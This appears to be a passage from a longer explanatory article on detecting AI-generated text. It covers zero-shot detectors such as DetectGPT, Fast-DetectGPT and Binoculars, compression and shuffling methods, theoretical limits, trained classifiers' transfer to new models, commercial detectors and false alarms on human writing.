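Many language models share a measurable tendency to write text whose words are, on average, easier to predict than those in human writing. A detector can often identify this tendency by using one language model to measure how predictable another model's text is. But language models do not inevitably write this way. The tendency's strength varies with the model, the sampling settings, the prompt and the language, and some human writing shows it too.

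### How zero-shot detectors score a text

Language models draw each token from a probability distribution. A zero-shot detector runs a scoring model over a text to check whether its tokens look like they were drawn this way. The simplest score is log-perplexity, the average −log *p* per token, which tends to be lower for machine-written text.

This score is unreliable because some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, whoever writes them. When La Cava and Tagarelli used the small model GPT-Neo for scoring, the median perplexity was 6.8 for machine-written poems and 6.4 for human-written recipes. A threshold that caught most of the poems would also flag most of the recipes. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a related difficulty, the "capybara problem". If a user asks a chatbot about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer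 is predictable given the request but has high perplexity when a detector scores it without the request.

Later detectors therefore compare the text's probability with a baseline. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, use reworded versions of the same passage. A second model, T5, replaces two-word spans covering about 15% of the words, and the detector repeats this about 100 times. The score is

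*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*),

where *x* is the passage, *x̃* is a reworded version and *p* is the scoring model's probability for the whole text. If the scoring model wrote the passage, T5's replacements usually lower the probability, because they displace words that the model itself chose. A human author's words were never the model's choices, so replacing them may raise the probability or lower it.

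Mitchell and colleagues interpret the score as curvature. They treat passages as points in a space of meanings, with log *p* as the height at each point. A machine-written passage tends to lie near a local peak, where log *p* falls in most directions and the curvature is therefore negative. If the rewordings were small random steps in this space, *d*(*x*) would be approximately minus half the sum of the second derivatives of log *p*. They also divide the score by the standard deviation of the rewordings' log-probabilities, which raises the AUROC by about 0.02.

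Scoring a hundred rewordings is slow. The method of Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, needs no rewordings and ran about 340 times faster in their test. At each position, it keeps the preceding text as it is and considers which other tokens a model might have drawn. The score is

(log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability that such alternatives would receive. If the same model supplies the alternatives and scores them, −*μ* is the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, added up over all positions.

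Suppose the text is "The capybara slept" and the scoring model gives these invented probabilities:

| Options at each position | ln *p* of the word used | Mean ln *p* | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.6, A 0.3, One 0.1 | −0.511 | −0.898 | 0.32 |
| capybara, dog, cat, horse: 0.25 each | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |
| slept 0.7, ran 0.2, sang 0.1 | −0.357 | −0.802 | 0.49 |
| Total | −2.254 | −3.086 | 0.81 |

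The standard deviation is √0.81 = 0.90, so the score is (−2.254 + 3.086) / 0.90 ≈ 0.92. "The capybara sang" would score −1.24. The word "capybara" does not affect either score, because the alternatives at that position were just as unlikely. A text 100 times as long with the same average surplus and variance per token would score ten times as high, so longer texts are easier to classify.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues propose, uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. It divides the text's log-perplexity by a cross-perplexity:

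*B* = [−(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *p*₁(*x*ᵢ)] / [−(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)]

Here *L* is the number of tokens, *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. Both models predict each token from the text before it. The numerator measures how improbable the text's tokens are under the first model, and the denominator measures how improbable the first model's predictions are, on average, under the second. An unusual subject raises both. A language model's choices should depart less from the first model's predictions than a person's would, so machine-written text should have a lower ratio.

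A paragraph GPT-4 wrote about a capybara had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as machine-written, but DetectGPT missed it.

### Why sampling alone is not the mark

Bao and colleagues report that machine-written passages typically score about 3 on their measure and human-written ones about 0. They suggest that models favour likely words because they learned from many people's writing, while an individual chooses words to express a particular meaning.

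Random drawing can't fully explain the gap. If a model draws every token from exactly the distribution that the detector uses, the expected value of log *p*(*x*) is *μ*, so its passages should score 0 on average. Human passages should also score about 0 if the scoring model's uncertainty about human text is well calibrated. A score of 3 means the passage contains likely tokens more often than the scoring model's probabilities imply.

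One possible cause is the sampling setting. Many systems choose each token only from the *k* most likely (top-*k* sampling) or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total (top-*p* sampling). Mitchell and colleagues tested both on five models. On news articles, the plain log-probability score had an average AUROC of 0.83 with unrestricted sampling, 0.87 with the 40 most likely tokens and 0.92 with a top-*p* total of 0.96. DetectGPT depended much less on this setting, improving only from 0.97 to 0.98.

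Instruction tuning may be another cause, but the evidence is mixed. Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo to score ChatGPT's news articles, and plain log-probability detected them with an AUROC of 0.96. Mitchell and colleagues obtained only 0.77 to 0.86 on news from five untuned models, even though each model scored its own text. ChatGPT's articles were apparently more predictable to an unrelated model than the untuned models' articles were to the models that wrote them. However, the AUROC for GPT-4, which is also tuned, was only 0.80, and the models differed in size and prompting as well as tuning.

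### When the writer is unknown

A detector rarely has access to the model that wrote a text, so it must score the text with a stand-in model. This works only to the extent that language models assign similar probabilities to the same words. Bao and colleagues measured how much detection worsens with a stand-in. In this table of AUROCs, GPT-Neo scores the text in both "stand-in" columns, and for Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-J supplies the alternative tokens.

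| Writer | DetectGPT, writer's own model | DetectGPT, stand-in | Fast-DetectGPT, writer's own model | Fast-DetectGPT, stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| GPT-J | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.975 | 0.940 |
| ChatGPT | – | 0.822 | – | 0.962 |
| GPT-4 | – | 0.623 | – | 0.906 |

Fast-DetectGPT performed almost as well with stand-ins, which is good evidence that these models share much of the mark. DetectGPT's performance dropped more, and it did poorly on GPT-4. The last two rows include medical answers instead of Wikipedia passages, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

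An AUROC of 0.906 may still be too low for practical use. On stories, Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, but catching 89% of GPT-4's texts required a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

Hans and colleagues report that their detector, Binoculars, caught over 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays, with false alarms on only 0.01% of human texts. It also detected text from LLaMA-2, which a detector trained on ChatGPT's output did unreliably. But they assume only that language models resemble one another more than they resemble people. This makes the mark similar to a component-level signature, except that it comes from overlapping training data and methods instead of a shared decoder.

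The scoring model also has to work well in the text's language. La Cava and Tagarelli tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on news articles that GPT-3.5 wrote in 18 languages. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the English articles, 24% of the Spanish, 76% of the German and all of the Arabic. Fast-DetectGPT missed 2%, 28%, 46% and 89% in the same languages. GPT-3.5 wrote all the articles, so a change of generator can't explain the differences between languages. Both detectors made few false alarms, so a separate threshold for each language might catch some of the missed articles.

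Paraphrasing provides the clearest evidence against a universal mark. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used other language models to repeatedly paraphrase machine-written news passages. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so it generally rated the paraphrases as more human than the real articles. Language models had written the paraphrases too, but their word choices were no longer the ones DetectGPT's scoring model would have made.

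### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that the signal survives in newer models but depends heavily on how people use them. For *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used six generators to write or revise Chinese texts in five domains, including news, law and literature. These are the AUROCs for three zero-shot scores:

| What the model did | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Plain log-probability |
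|---|---|---|---|
| Continued a 30-token human opening | 0.874 | 0.725 | 0.743 |
| Wrote from a task description | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.758 |
| Also received the key content | 0.794 | 0.608 | 0.730 |
| Also received domain-specific constraints | 0.752 | 0.600 | 0.694 |
| Lightly rewrote a human text | 0.626 | 0.585 | 0.634 |
| Deeply rewrote a human text | 0.648 | 0.525 | 0.629 |

More detailed prompts made detection harder. This may be the capybara problem again, since the detector isn't given the prompt that explains the text's content. Rewritten text was even harder to detect, although a model produced the final version there too.

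Fast-DetectGPT did worse than plain log-probability in every row, the reverse of its results in English. A signal remained, since the best zero-shot detector in the benchmark, SpecDetect, had an AUROC of 0.895 on continuations. The weaker results don't show that newer models are harder to detect, because the language and prompts also differed from those in the earlier tests.

Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *C-ReD*, tested detectors on Chinese text from nine models, including Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The detectors' performance varied substantially between models, and text from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was particularly hard to detect.

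Which detector best captures the shared tendency also depends on the data. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report a macro-F1 of 0.868 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.733 for Binoculars on English scientific abstracts from COLING-2025, whose generators include GPT-4o and Llama 3. On peer reviews from the same resource, the scores were 0.946 and 0.804.

### Shuffling and compression

Luminol-AIDetect, a shuffling method by La Cava and Tagarelli, aims to depend less on a stand-in for the writer. It still uses a scoring model, but it compares that model's perplexity on the text before and after shuffling. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if a paragraph has only one sentence. The detector then computes the sum, difference and ratio of the two perplexities, among other features, checks whether each value is more typical of human or machine text, and classifies the text by majority vote.

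La Cava and Tagarelli fitted the detector's machine distributions to GPT-3 text alone and tested it on eleven generators from the RAID benchmark, including GPT-4 and Mistral. The detector averaged a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 3.1% miss rate, compared with 0.5% and 1.7% for Binoculars. These results are strong, given that most of the generators were not used in the fitting. However, they chose one setting to minimize false alarms and another to minimize misses, so a single setting may not achieve both rates.

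Paragraph breaks may also explain part of the shuffling effect. Every human text in the benchmark is a single paragraph, while machine texts often have several. The table gives the median ratio of perplexity after shuffling to perplexity before it.

| Domain | Average paragraphs per machine text | Machine ratio | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 2.4 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Reddit posts | 3.6 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
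| Reviews | 3.6 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Books | 4.2 | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| Wikipedia | 6.3 | 1.44 | 1.23 |
| News | 9.7 | 11.05 | 1.27 |
| Recipes | 15.2 | 4.33 | 1.34 |
| Poems | 18.6 | 14.23 | 1.09 |

The very large ratios occur only in the three domains where machine texts have the most paragraphs. Many of those paragraphs contain only one sentence, so the procedure scrambles their words, which disrupts a text far more than reordering sentences. The large ratios would then be an artifact of how the texts were collected, like the line breaks in scientific abstracts.

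Shuffling affected human and machine abstracts almost equally, yet the detector still caught 85% of the machine ones. Ordinary perplexity could explain this, since its median was 4.5 for machine abstracts and 10.9 for human ones. Smaller differences in the shuffling ratio remain in the other four domains and may be real. Removing the paragraph breaks from all the texts before shuffling would test whether they are.

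File compression can reveal differences between human and machine text without using a language model. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compressed texts with gzip, a standard program that saves space by replacing repeated strings. They divided each text's compressed size by its original size, so a lower ratio indicates more repetition. They compared human continuations of English texts with continuations by two GPT-4o models and four Llama 3.1 models. At similar lengths, the machine texts had lower ratios on average. After about 20 sentences, the machine ratio kept falling while the human ratio levelled off.

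Even so, the difference varied by model. GPT-4o's texts were furthest from human writing, Llama's fell between the two, and instruction-tuned Llama models were closer to people than untuned ones. Earlier sections described tuning having the opposite effect on punctuation and on the scores of AI-text detectors, so whether tuning makes a model's text more human can depend on the measure.

Hadad and colleagues also trained a classifier on compression and related features. It distinguished people, GPT models and Llama models with 93% accuracy, so these features contain a good deal of information about the model family. It also separated human from machine text with 93% accuracy, but always answering "machine" would be right 86% of the time if all seven writers contributed equally.

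The direction of the difference can also change. Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were slightly less compressible than human posts on Reddit. A classifier trained on the two sites could still tell their posts apart with 88% accuracy, but a rule that treats compressible text as machine-written would have been more likely to flag the human posts.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) found a similar reversal in a sample of 200 English texts from M4, where most of the machine writing came from an older model, Bloomz. GPT-2 predicted the machine texts more easily than the human texts (perplexity of 30 versus 40), but the machine texts compressed less well. Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose likely continuations while using a wider vocabulary. Length may also have contributed, because short texts compress poorly and the machine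 texts contained fewer verbs, which may mean they were shorter.

In one set of tests, Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.217 on text from Bloomz. It may have scored that text as more human than human writing. But the evaluation may instead have read the scores backwards. Binoculars gives machine text low scores, so treating high scores as a sign of machine text would turn an AUROC of 0.783 into 0.217.

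### False alarms on predictable human writing

A person can also choose likely words. Suppose the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the most likely token at every position and divides the rest equally among ten others. A writer who picks the most likely token 100 times in a row gets a Fast-DetectGPT score of about 3.3, slightly above the typical machine score. The score is this high because the baseline adjusts for the model's confidence but not for a writer who always picks the most likely token.

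Detectors can give high scores to human-written passages that the scoring model has memorised. A famous speech or a standard legal clause may appear so often in the model's training data that the model predicts nearly every word. Hans and colleagues describe the Binoculars score as a measure of whether a similar language model could have generated the text. A model could generate a memorised passage whoever wrote it, so a high detection score is weak evidence of authorship for well-known text.

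Formulaic prose presents a similar risk. Creanga and Dinu tested a trained classifier that flagged 76.3% of human scientific abstracts at its default threshold. It still ranked machine abstracts above human ones almost perfectly, so the threshold was badly placed for formal writing. But the gap between their scores was narrow, and a threshold strict enough to remove all false alarms reduced detection to 1.2% across the machine texts. This result is not direct evidence about zero-shot detectors, which use different features.

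Non-native speakers may rely more on common words and set phrases. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which commercial detectors flagged 48% to 76% of essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, as machine-written.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the study did not test DetectGPT. They argue that the study's results show the advantage of zero-shot methods, which generalise well to any text from the model they are built to detect. This reply addresses missed machine text but not false accusations against people. Bao and colleagues accept that Fast-DetectGPT may raise more false alarms on non-native writing and propose scoring models trained on more representative text. Such a model might better predict non-native writers' constructions, but this could make their writing look even more machine-like unless the baseline changes too.

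Hans and colleagues emphasise very low false-alarm rates across varied human writing. This is the right requirement, but a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of the human texts come from a group with a 50% false-alarm rate and the detector flags no other human texts, the overall rate is only 0.5%. Evaluators therefore need to report the rate for each group.

### The limit on detection

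Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection must become less reliable as machine text approaches human text. Their theorem uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of writer give to any set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, gives the bound for any detector as

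AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The bound follows from the definition of TV. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, whichever texts it flags, and can never exceed 1. Averaging this maximum detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives the formula. If TV = 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. With 1% false alarms, the best detector would then catch at most 11% of machine texts.

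The theorem does not establish that TV is small, and it implies that a high AUROC requires a large TV. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.962 on ChatGPT requires a TV of at least 0.72 for the texts in that test, and its 0.906 on GPT-4 requires at least 0.57.

Sadasivan and colleagues present simulations and estimates suggesting that the total variation distance between human and machine text may be smaller for more advanced models. They also note that someone could train a model to imitate a particular person or group. Mitchell and colleagues reply that DetectGPT still works on very large models, so the distance may not shrink steadily with scale. However, its average AUROC on two models with 175 billion parameters was 0.83, lower than on most of the smaller models they tested. This lower score does not prove that the distance shrank, because a better detector might have found differences that DetectGPT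 missed.

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, object that a detector may have more than one sample to judge. They prove that if the total variation distance between human and machine text is above zero for a single sample, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows.

For example, suppose machine and human posts differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human ones. TV is then 0.1, and the feature gives an AUROC of 0.55 on a single post. If a detector counts the feature in 100 independent posts from the same account, the AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 posts it exceeds 0.99. This assumes that one writer, human or machine, produced all the posts.

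A longer document can also supply more evidence, although its sentences are not independent. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) therefore calls the conclusion drawn from the original bound pessimistic, and notes that the reply also covers dependent samples. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did better on longer texts. DetectGPT did not always improve, and its accuracy on GPT-4's stories fell beyond about 90 words.

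The two theorems are compatible because the bound still applies when total variation is measured between whole documents or collections instead of single samples. The more important limitation of the reply is that its ideal detector compares the text's exact probabilities under the human and machine distributions, neither of which is available when the model is unseen. Extra text then helps only if the detector's score differs consistently between that model's text and the human writing it must not flag.

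## Do classifiers trained on many language models catch the next one?

Classifiers trained on many language models usually catch the next one, but they miss most of the text from some new models. In the most detailed test, classifiers trained on text from a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the texts from each of 18 later models, but only 27% and 4% from two others. Adding more models to the training data helps mainly when one of them writes like the new model. Trained classifiers tend to beat zero-shot detectors on the kind of text they were trained on, but outdated classifiers can do worse than chance.

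### How a classifier learns to recognise machine text

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which turns a passage into a list of activations *h*. They add an output layer that estimates the probability of machine authorship as σ(*w*ᵀ*h* + *b*), the same form as the lie probe described earlier. They fine-tune the classifier on labelled human and machine passages, adjusting *w*, *b* and the pretrained weights to reduce the average loss, −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. A machine passage given a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one given 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The classifier can lower this loss by recognising patterns specific to the models in its training data.

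Classifiers learn those habits easily. The ones that Sun and colleagues trained to tell models apart were still 88% to 99% accurate on answers to prompts from other collections. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% or 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the responses. A classifier could barely tell which sampling method a single model had used (at most 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing), so the habits come mainly from the model itself.

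A classifier trained only to separate human from machine text can pick up the same source-specific marks. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a conventional encoder for this task on text from three model families and plotted the features it used. The machine texts formed a separate cluster for each family.

### Holding out whole families of models

Pu and colleagues used MAGE, a benchmark with text from 27 models in seven families. They trained detectors on two to five families and tested them on two others, OPT and FLAN-T5. The training set always had 12,000 texts, so adding families meant using fewer texts from each. The table gives accuracy for an ordinary BERT classifier and for their own detector, which they trained with a penalty for keeping information that identifies the generator. Random guessing would give about 50%.

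| Families in training | OPT: BERT | OPT: penalised detector | FLAN-T5: BERT | FLAN-T5: penalised detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.8% | 73.1% | 51.2% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 73.1% | 73.9% | 52.9% | 57.0% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 80.5% | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 83.2% | 58.1% | 64.5% |

Training on more families improved both detectors on both tests, even without extra data. The penalty also helped more as families were added, perhaps because two families offer few differences to suppress. But another trained method in the comparison, IT:CLUST, did no better on OPT with five families (68.4%) than with two (69.4%).

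Pu and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the volume of training data, but this experiment kept the volume fixed, so it can't compare the two. It also can't separate the effect of how many families were used from the effect of which ones, because a newly added family may happen to produce text similar to OPT's.

When trained on six model families and tested on the seventh, without the 12,000-text limit, BERT had an accuracy ranging from 60.9% on FLAN-T5 to 96.7% on the EleutherAI models. An average over the seven would be a poor predictor of its accuracy on an eighth.

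### The benchmarks and their age

Researchers still compare detectors on MAGE and RAID, another large benchmark, but both had their main publication in 2024 and their machine texts come from models that are now old. Pu and colleagues tested MAGE-trained detectors on about 800 texts from each of several later models. BERT's accuracy was 61.0% on GPT-5, 63.3% on DeepSeek-R1 and 51.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The penalised detector reached 68.7%, 71.0% and 57.1%, still far too low for practical use. Some of the errors may come from unfamiliar subject matter or a badly placed threshold. Even so, success on a held-out family from MAGE is weak evidence that a detector will work on current models.

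*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a check of two commercial detectors. The human passages came from RAID, but newer models wrote the machine passages because RAID's own generators were comparatively old.

C-ReD, the Chinese benchmark introduced earlier, includes text from more recent models. Qing and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on seven of its nine models and held out Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fine-tuning greatly improved detection of the held-out models too, and the detectors did only slightly worse on them than on the seven training models. All nine models date from roughly the same period, so this tests transfer to other models of that period better than transfer to a new generation.

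Detectors trained on C-ReD's question-and-answer texts were also tested on Chinese answers from an older collection, M4. This training raised a RoBERTa classifier's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.82 on ChatGPT's answers, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 on those of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. ChatGPT was not really a new source, because the training data included GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind it. A larger RoBERTa improved by similar amounts on both, from 0.57 to 0.89 on ChatGPT and from 0.40 to 0.74 on davinci-003, so training on recent models can also help with an older one.

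### New models in order of release

A deployed detector has to handle new models in the order companies release them. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, reproduced this situation with 23 models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced 4,000 abstracts, published in a scientific journal before 2019, to bullet points and then expanded those into new abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno standardized quotation marks, dashes and other typography to plain forms in both the original and generated abstracts, which removed one likely collection artifact.

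They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 3,164 original abstracts and an equal number of rewrites, and set each threshold for 1% false alarms on other human abstracts. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught a median of 95.4% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, and never less than 85.5%. The two failures were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family. These are the detection rates for those two:

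| Detector | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the model itself | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Trained on the company's earlier models | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on a mixture of all 23 models | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (zero-shot) | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The first row shows that a detector can distinguish both GPT-5's and Muse-Glimmer's rewrites from human writing, but detectors trained on earlier models had not learned to use the differences. Loosening the threshold to allow 5% false alarms recovered only some of the loss. At that threshold, the detectors trained on earlier models caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

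Age alone does not explain the failures. A detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released almost two years later. One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onwards. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI models, in turn, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. A developer who replaces old training data with new therefore risks missing text from older models that people still use.

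Keeping all the models also has drawbacks. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each trained on one model's output, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because the detectors wrongly flagged partly different ones. A single threshold for the whole group reduced the false alarms to 1.1%, but the group then missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The single detector trained on a mixture missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although its training data included some from that model.

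### Commercial detectors

The same test included Pangram, a commercial detector that at least one conference and one journal use to screen submissions. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even with the label "AI-assisted" counted as a correct detection. Nakajima and Mizuno had no access to Pangram's training data. It may well have included GPT-5's output but not Muse-Glimmer's, since GPT-5 had been public for a year when they ran the test and Muse-Glimmer for only about a month. Across all 23 models, however, they found no significant relationship between release date and the share of rewrites Pangram missed.

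Muse-Glimmer may also have changed the abstracts less. By a standard measure of similarity in meaning, its rewrites and Qwen2.5's were on average the closest to the originals, and GPT-5's were the furthest. Muse-Glimmer also kept the most numbers from the originals. Light rewriting leaves fewer of a model's own choices to detect, so novelty probably doesn't fully explain the high miss rate.

Detectors did much better on text that a model wrote from scratch. *Synthetic Sources?* reports that Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, caught all 200 passages from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and flagged none of 200 human ones. With samples this small, the true error rates could be as high as about 1.5%. The test also doesn't show whether the companies had already trained their detectors on text from these models.

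Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested the newer Pangram 4.1 on documents from 24 public datasets. It caught 97% of the fully machine-written documents and flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by humans. One team member works for Pangram, so this test is less independent than the others.

General-purpose models now do about as well as trained detectors, without being trained for the task. Desai and colleagues asked them who had written each document. Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of the machine-written documents, with one false alarm. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These models were probably trained on a lot of machine-written text, so we can't assume they had no exposure to other models' writing.

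The prompted models may also have been trained on public datasets, so Desai and colleagues included 200 stories from after those models' training cutoffs. Accuracy on these stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also used 1,000 news articles published after every tested model's release. The prompted models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of these articles, but nobody knows who wrote them, and two detectors can agree because they make the same mistake.

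False-alarm rates can be much higher on messier text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an open Pangram model flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones, though all the pages dated from before GPT-3.5. The thresholds used had given 1% false alarms on benchmark text. The rate also depends on which labels count as machine use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero when only "AI" labels counted, but many more when "mixed" labels did too. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels and accepting low-confidence verdicts raised the rate roughly tenfold.

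### Trained and zero-shot detectors on the same text

On MAGE, a plain BERT classifier beat all three zero-shot methods on every held-out model family. Its lead over the best of them ranged from about 2 percentage points on FLAN-T5 to 15 on GLM. But IT:CLUST, which was also trained, did worse than the best zero-shot method on six of the seven families.

Trained detectors had a larger lead on the scientific abstracts. Even on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, where they failed badly, they caught more rewrites than Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. For every model, those two missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites, and their median AUROCs were 0.67 and 0.65. But the trained detectors had learned from abstracts in the same journal, while the zero-shot detectors used those abstracts only to set a threshold. Rewritten text is also especially hard for zero-shot methods, as C-HAT-Bench showed.

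The ranking of the two kinds of detector is less consistent when neither was trained on the test data. The table gives the highest AUROC among public detectors of each kind on two Chinese benchmarks, C-ReD and C-HAT-Bench.

| Text | Best trained detector | Best zero-shot detector |
|---|---|---|
| C-ReD: film reviews | 0.973 | 0.886 |
| C-ReD: school essays | 0.914 | 0.953 |
| C-ReD: questions and answers | 0.976 | 0.973 |
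| C-ReD: news | 0.865 | 0.941 |
| C-ReD: academic writing | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| C-HAT-Bench: continuation of a human opening | 0.979 | 0.895 |
| C-HAT-Bench: written from a task description | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| C-HAT-Bench: key content also supplied | 0.855 | 0.882 |
| C-HAT-Bench: light rewriting | 0.730 | 0.763 |
| C-HAT-Bench: deep rewriting | 0.800 | 0.773 |

Which kind of detector scores higher depends on the subject matter and on how the model produced the text. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results also inflates the scores in both columns. For example, the detector with the two highest scores in the table had an AUROC of only 0.668 on lightly rewritten text in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

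*TSM-Bench* (2026) found that detection accuracy also depends on the task in Wikipedia editing. On generic machine text, every off-the-shelf detector it tested, including Binoculars, was more than 93% accurate. On text from realistic editing tasks, trained detectors averaged between 79.7% and 91.8%, and zero-shot methods averaged no more than 64.7%. These averages cover six generators and do not separate out generators unseen in training.

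The age of a trained detector matters more consistently. OpenAI's 2019 detector, a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output, had AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.58 across the conditions in C-HAT-Bench. On C-ReD's academic writing, it scored 0.43, while plain log-probability, a zero-shot method, scored 0.73. A zero-shot detector is therefore often better than an old classifier, but a classifier trained recently on similar text is usually better than either.

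### Learning style from human writing

Another approach is to learn what distinguishes writers' styles before trying to detect AI text. In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) trained an encoder on Reddit posts by 63,184 people. A language model, Mistral-7B, paraphrased each post, and a second model had to reconstruct the original from the paraphrase and two summaries of the original. One summary came from a fixed encoder that captures meaning. The other came from the encoder being trained, which could help most by recording what the paraphrase had changed, such as punctuation, syntax and word choice.

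Their detector finds text from a particular model by averaging the style features of a few known examples and measuring how close a new text is to that average. They scored it by the area under the part of the ROC curve with a false alarm rate of at most 1%, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With one example it scored 69, the same as Binoculars, and with five it scored 96. Three classifiers trained on other data scored between 50 and 64.

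The encoder had not been trained on outputs from any of the tested models, but the detector was given examples from the model it had to detect. The method is therefore a quick way to adapt to a new model once someone has identified it, but the experiment did not test detection of an unseen source.

Their other detector needs no examples of the new model. It learns a centre point for machine writing in the space of style features and classifies texts far from that point as human, on the reasoning that people's styles vary more than language models' do. This resembles one-class detection with the roles reversed, except that training also uses human texts as contrasting examples. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that it nearly matches a fully supervised classifier on familiar data and generalises better to unseen models. It would probably mistake text from a new model with an unusual style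 for human writing, because that text would fall far from the centre.

### Breadth, kinship or a common property?

Kinship between models explains most of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the vocabularies of each pair of models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P*‖*M*) + ½ *D*(*Q*‖*M*),

where *P* and *Q* are the models' word frequencies, *M* is their average and *D*(*P*‖*M*) = Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)], summed over all words *w*. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no words in common. The larger the divergence, the worse detectors transferred between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. The correlation was still −0.80 after they controlled for release dates, companies and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were the two models whose vocabularies differed most from those of their companies'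 earlier models.

Training on more models helped only in some cases. A detector trained on OpenAI's six models before GPT-5 caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, and adding five models from Meta and Alibaba changed this to 26.7%. But detectors trained on every available rewrite from pools of 12 to 22 earlier models caught between a third and just over half of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% when trained on Meta's models alone. Models from different companies can also write alike, since a detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, from the same month.

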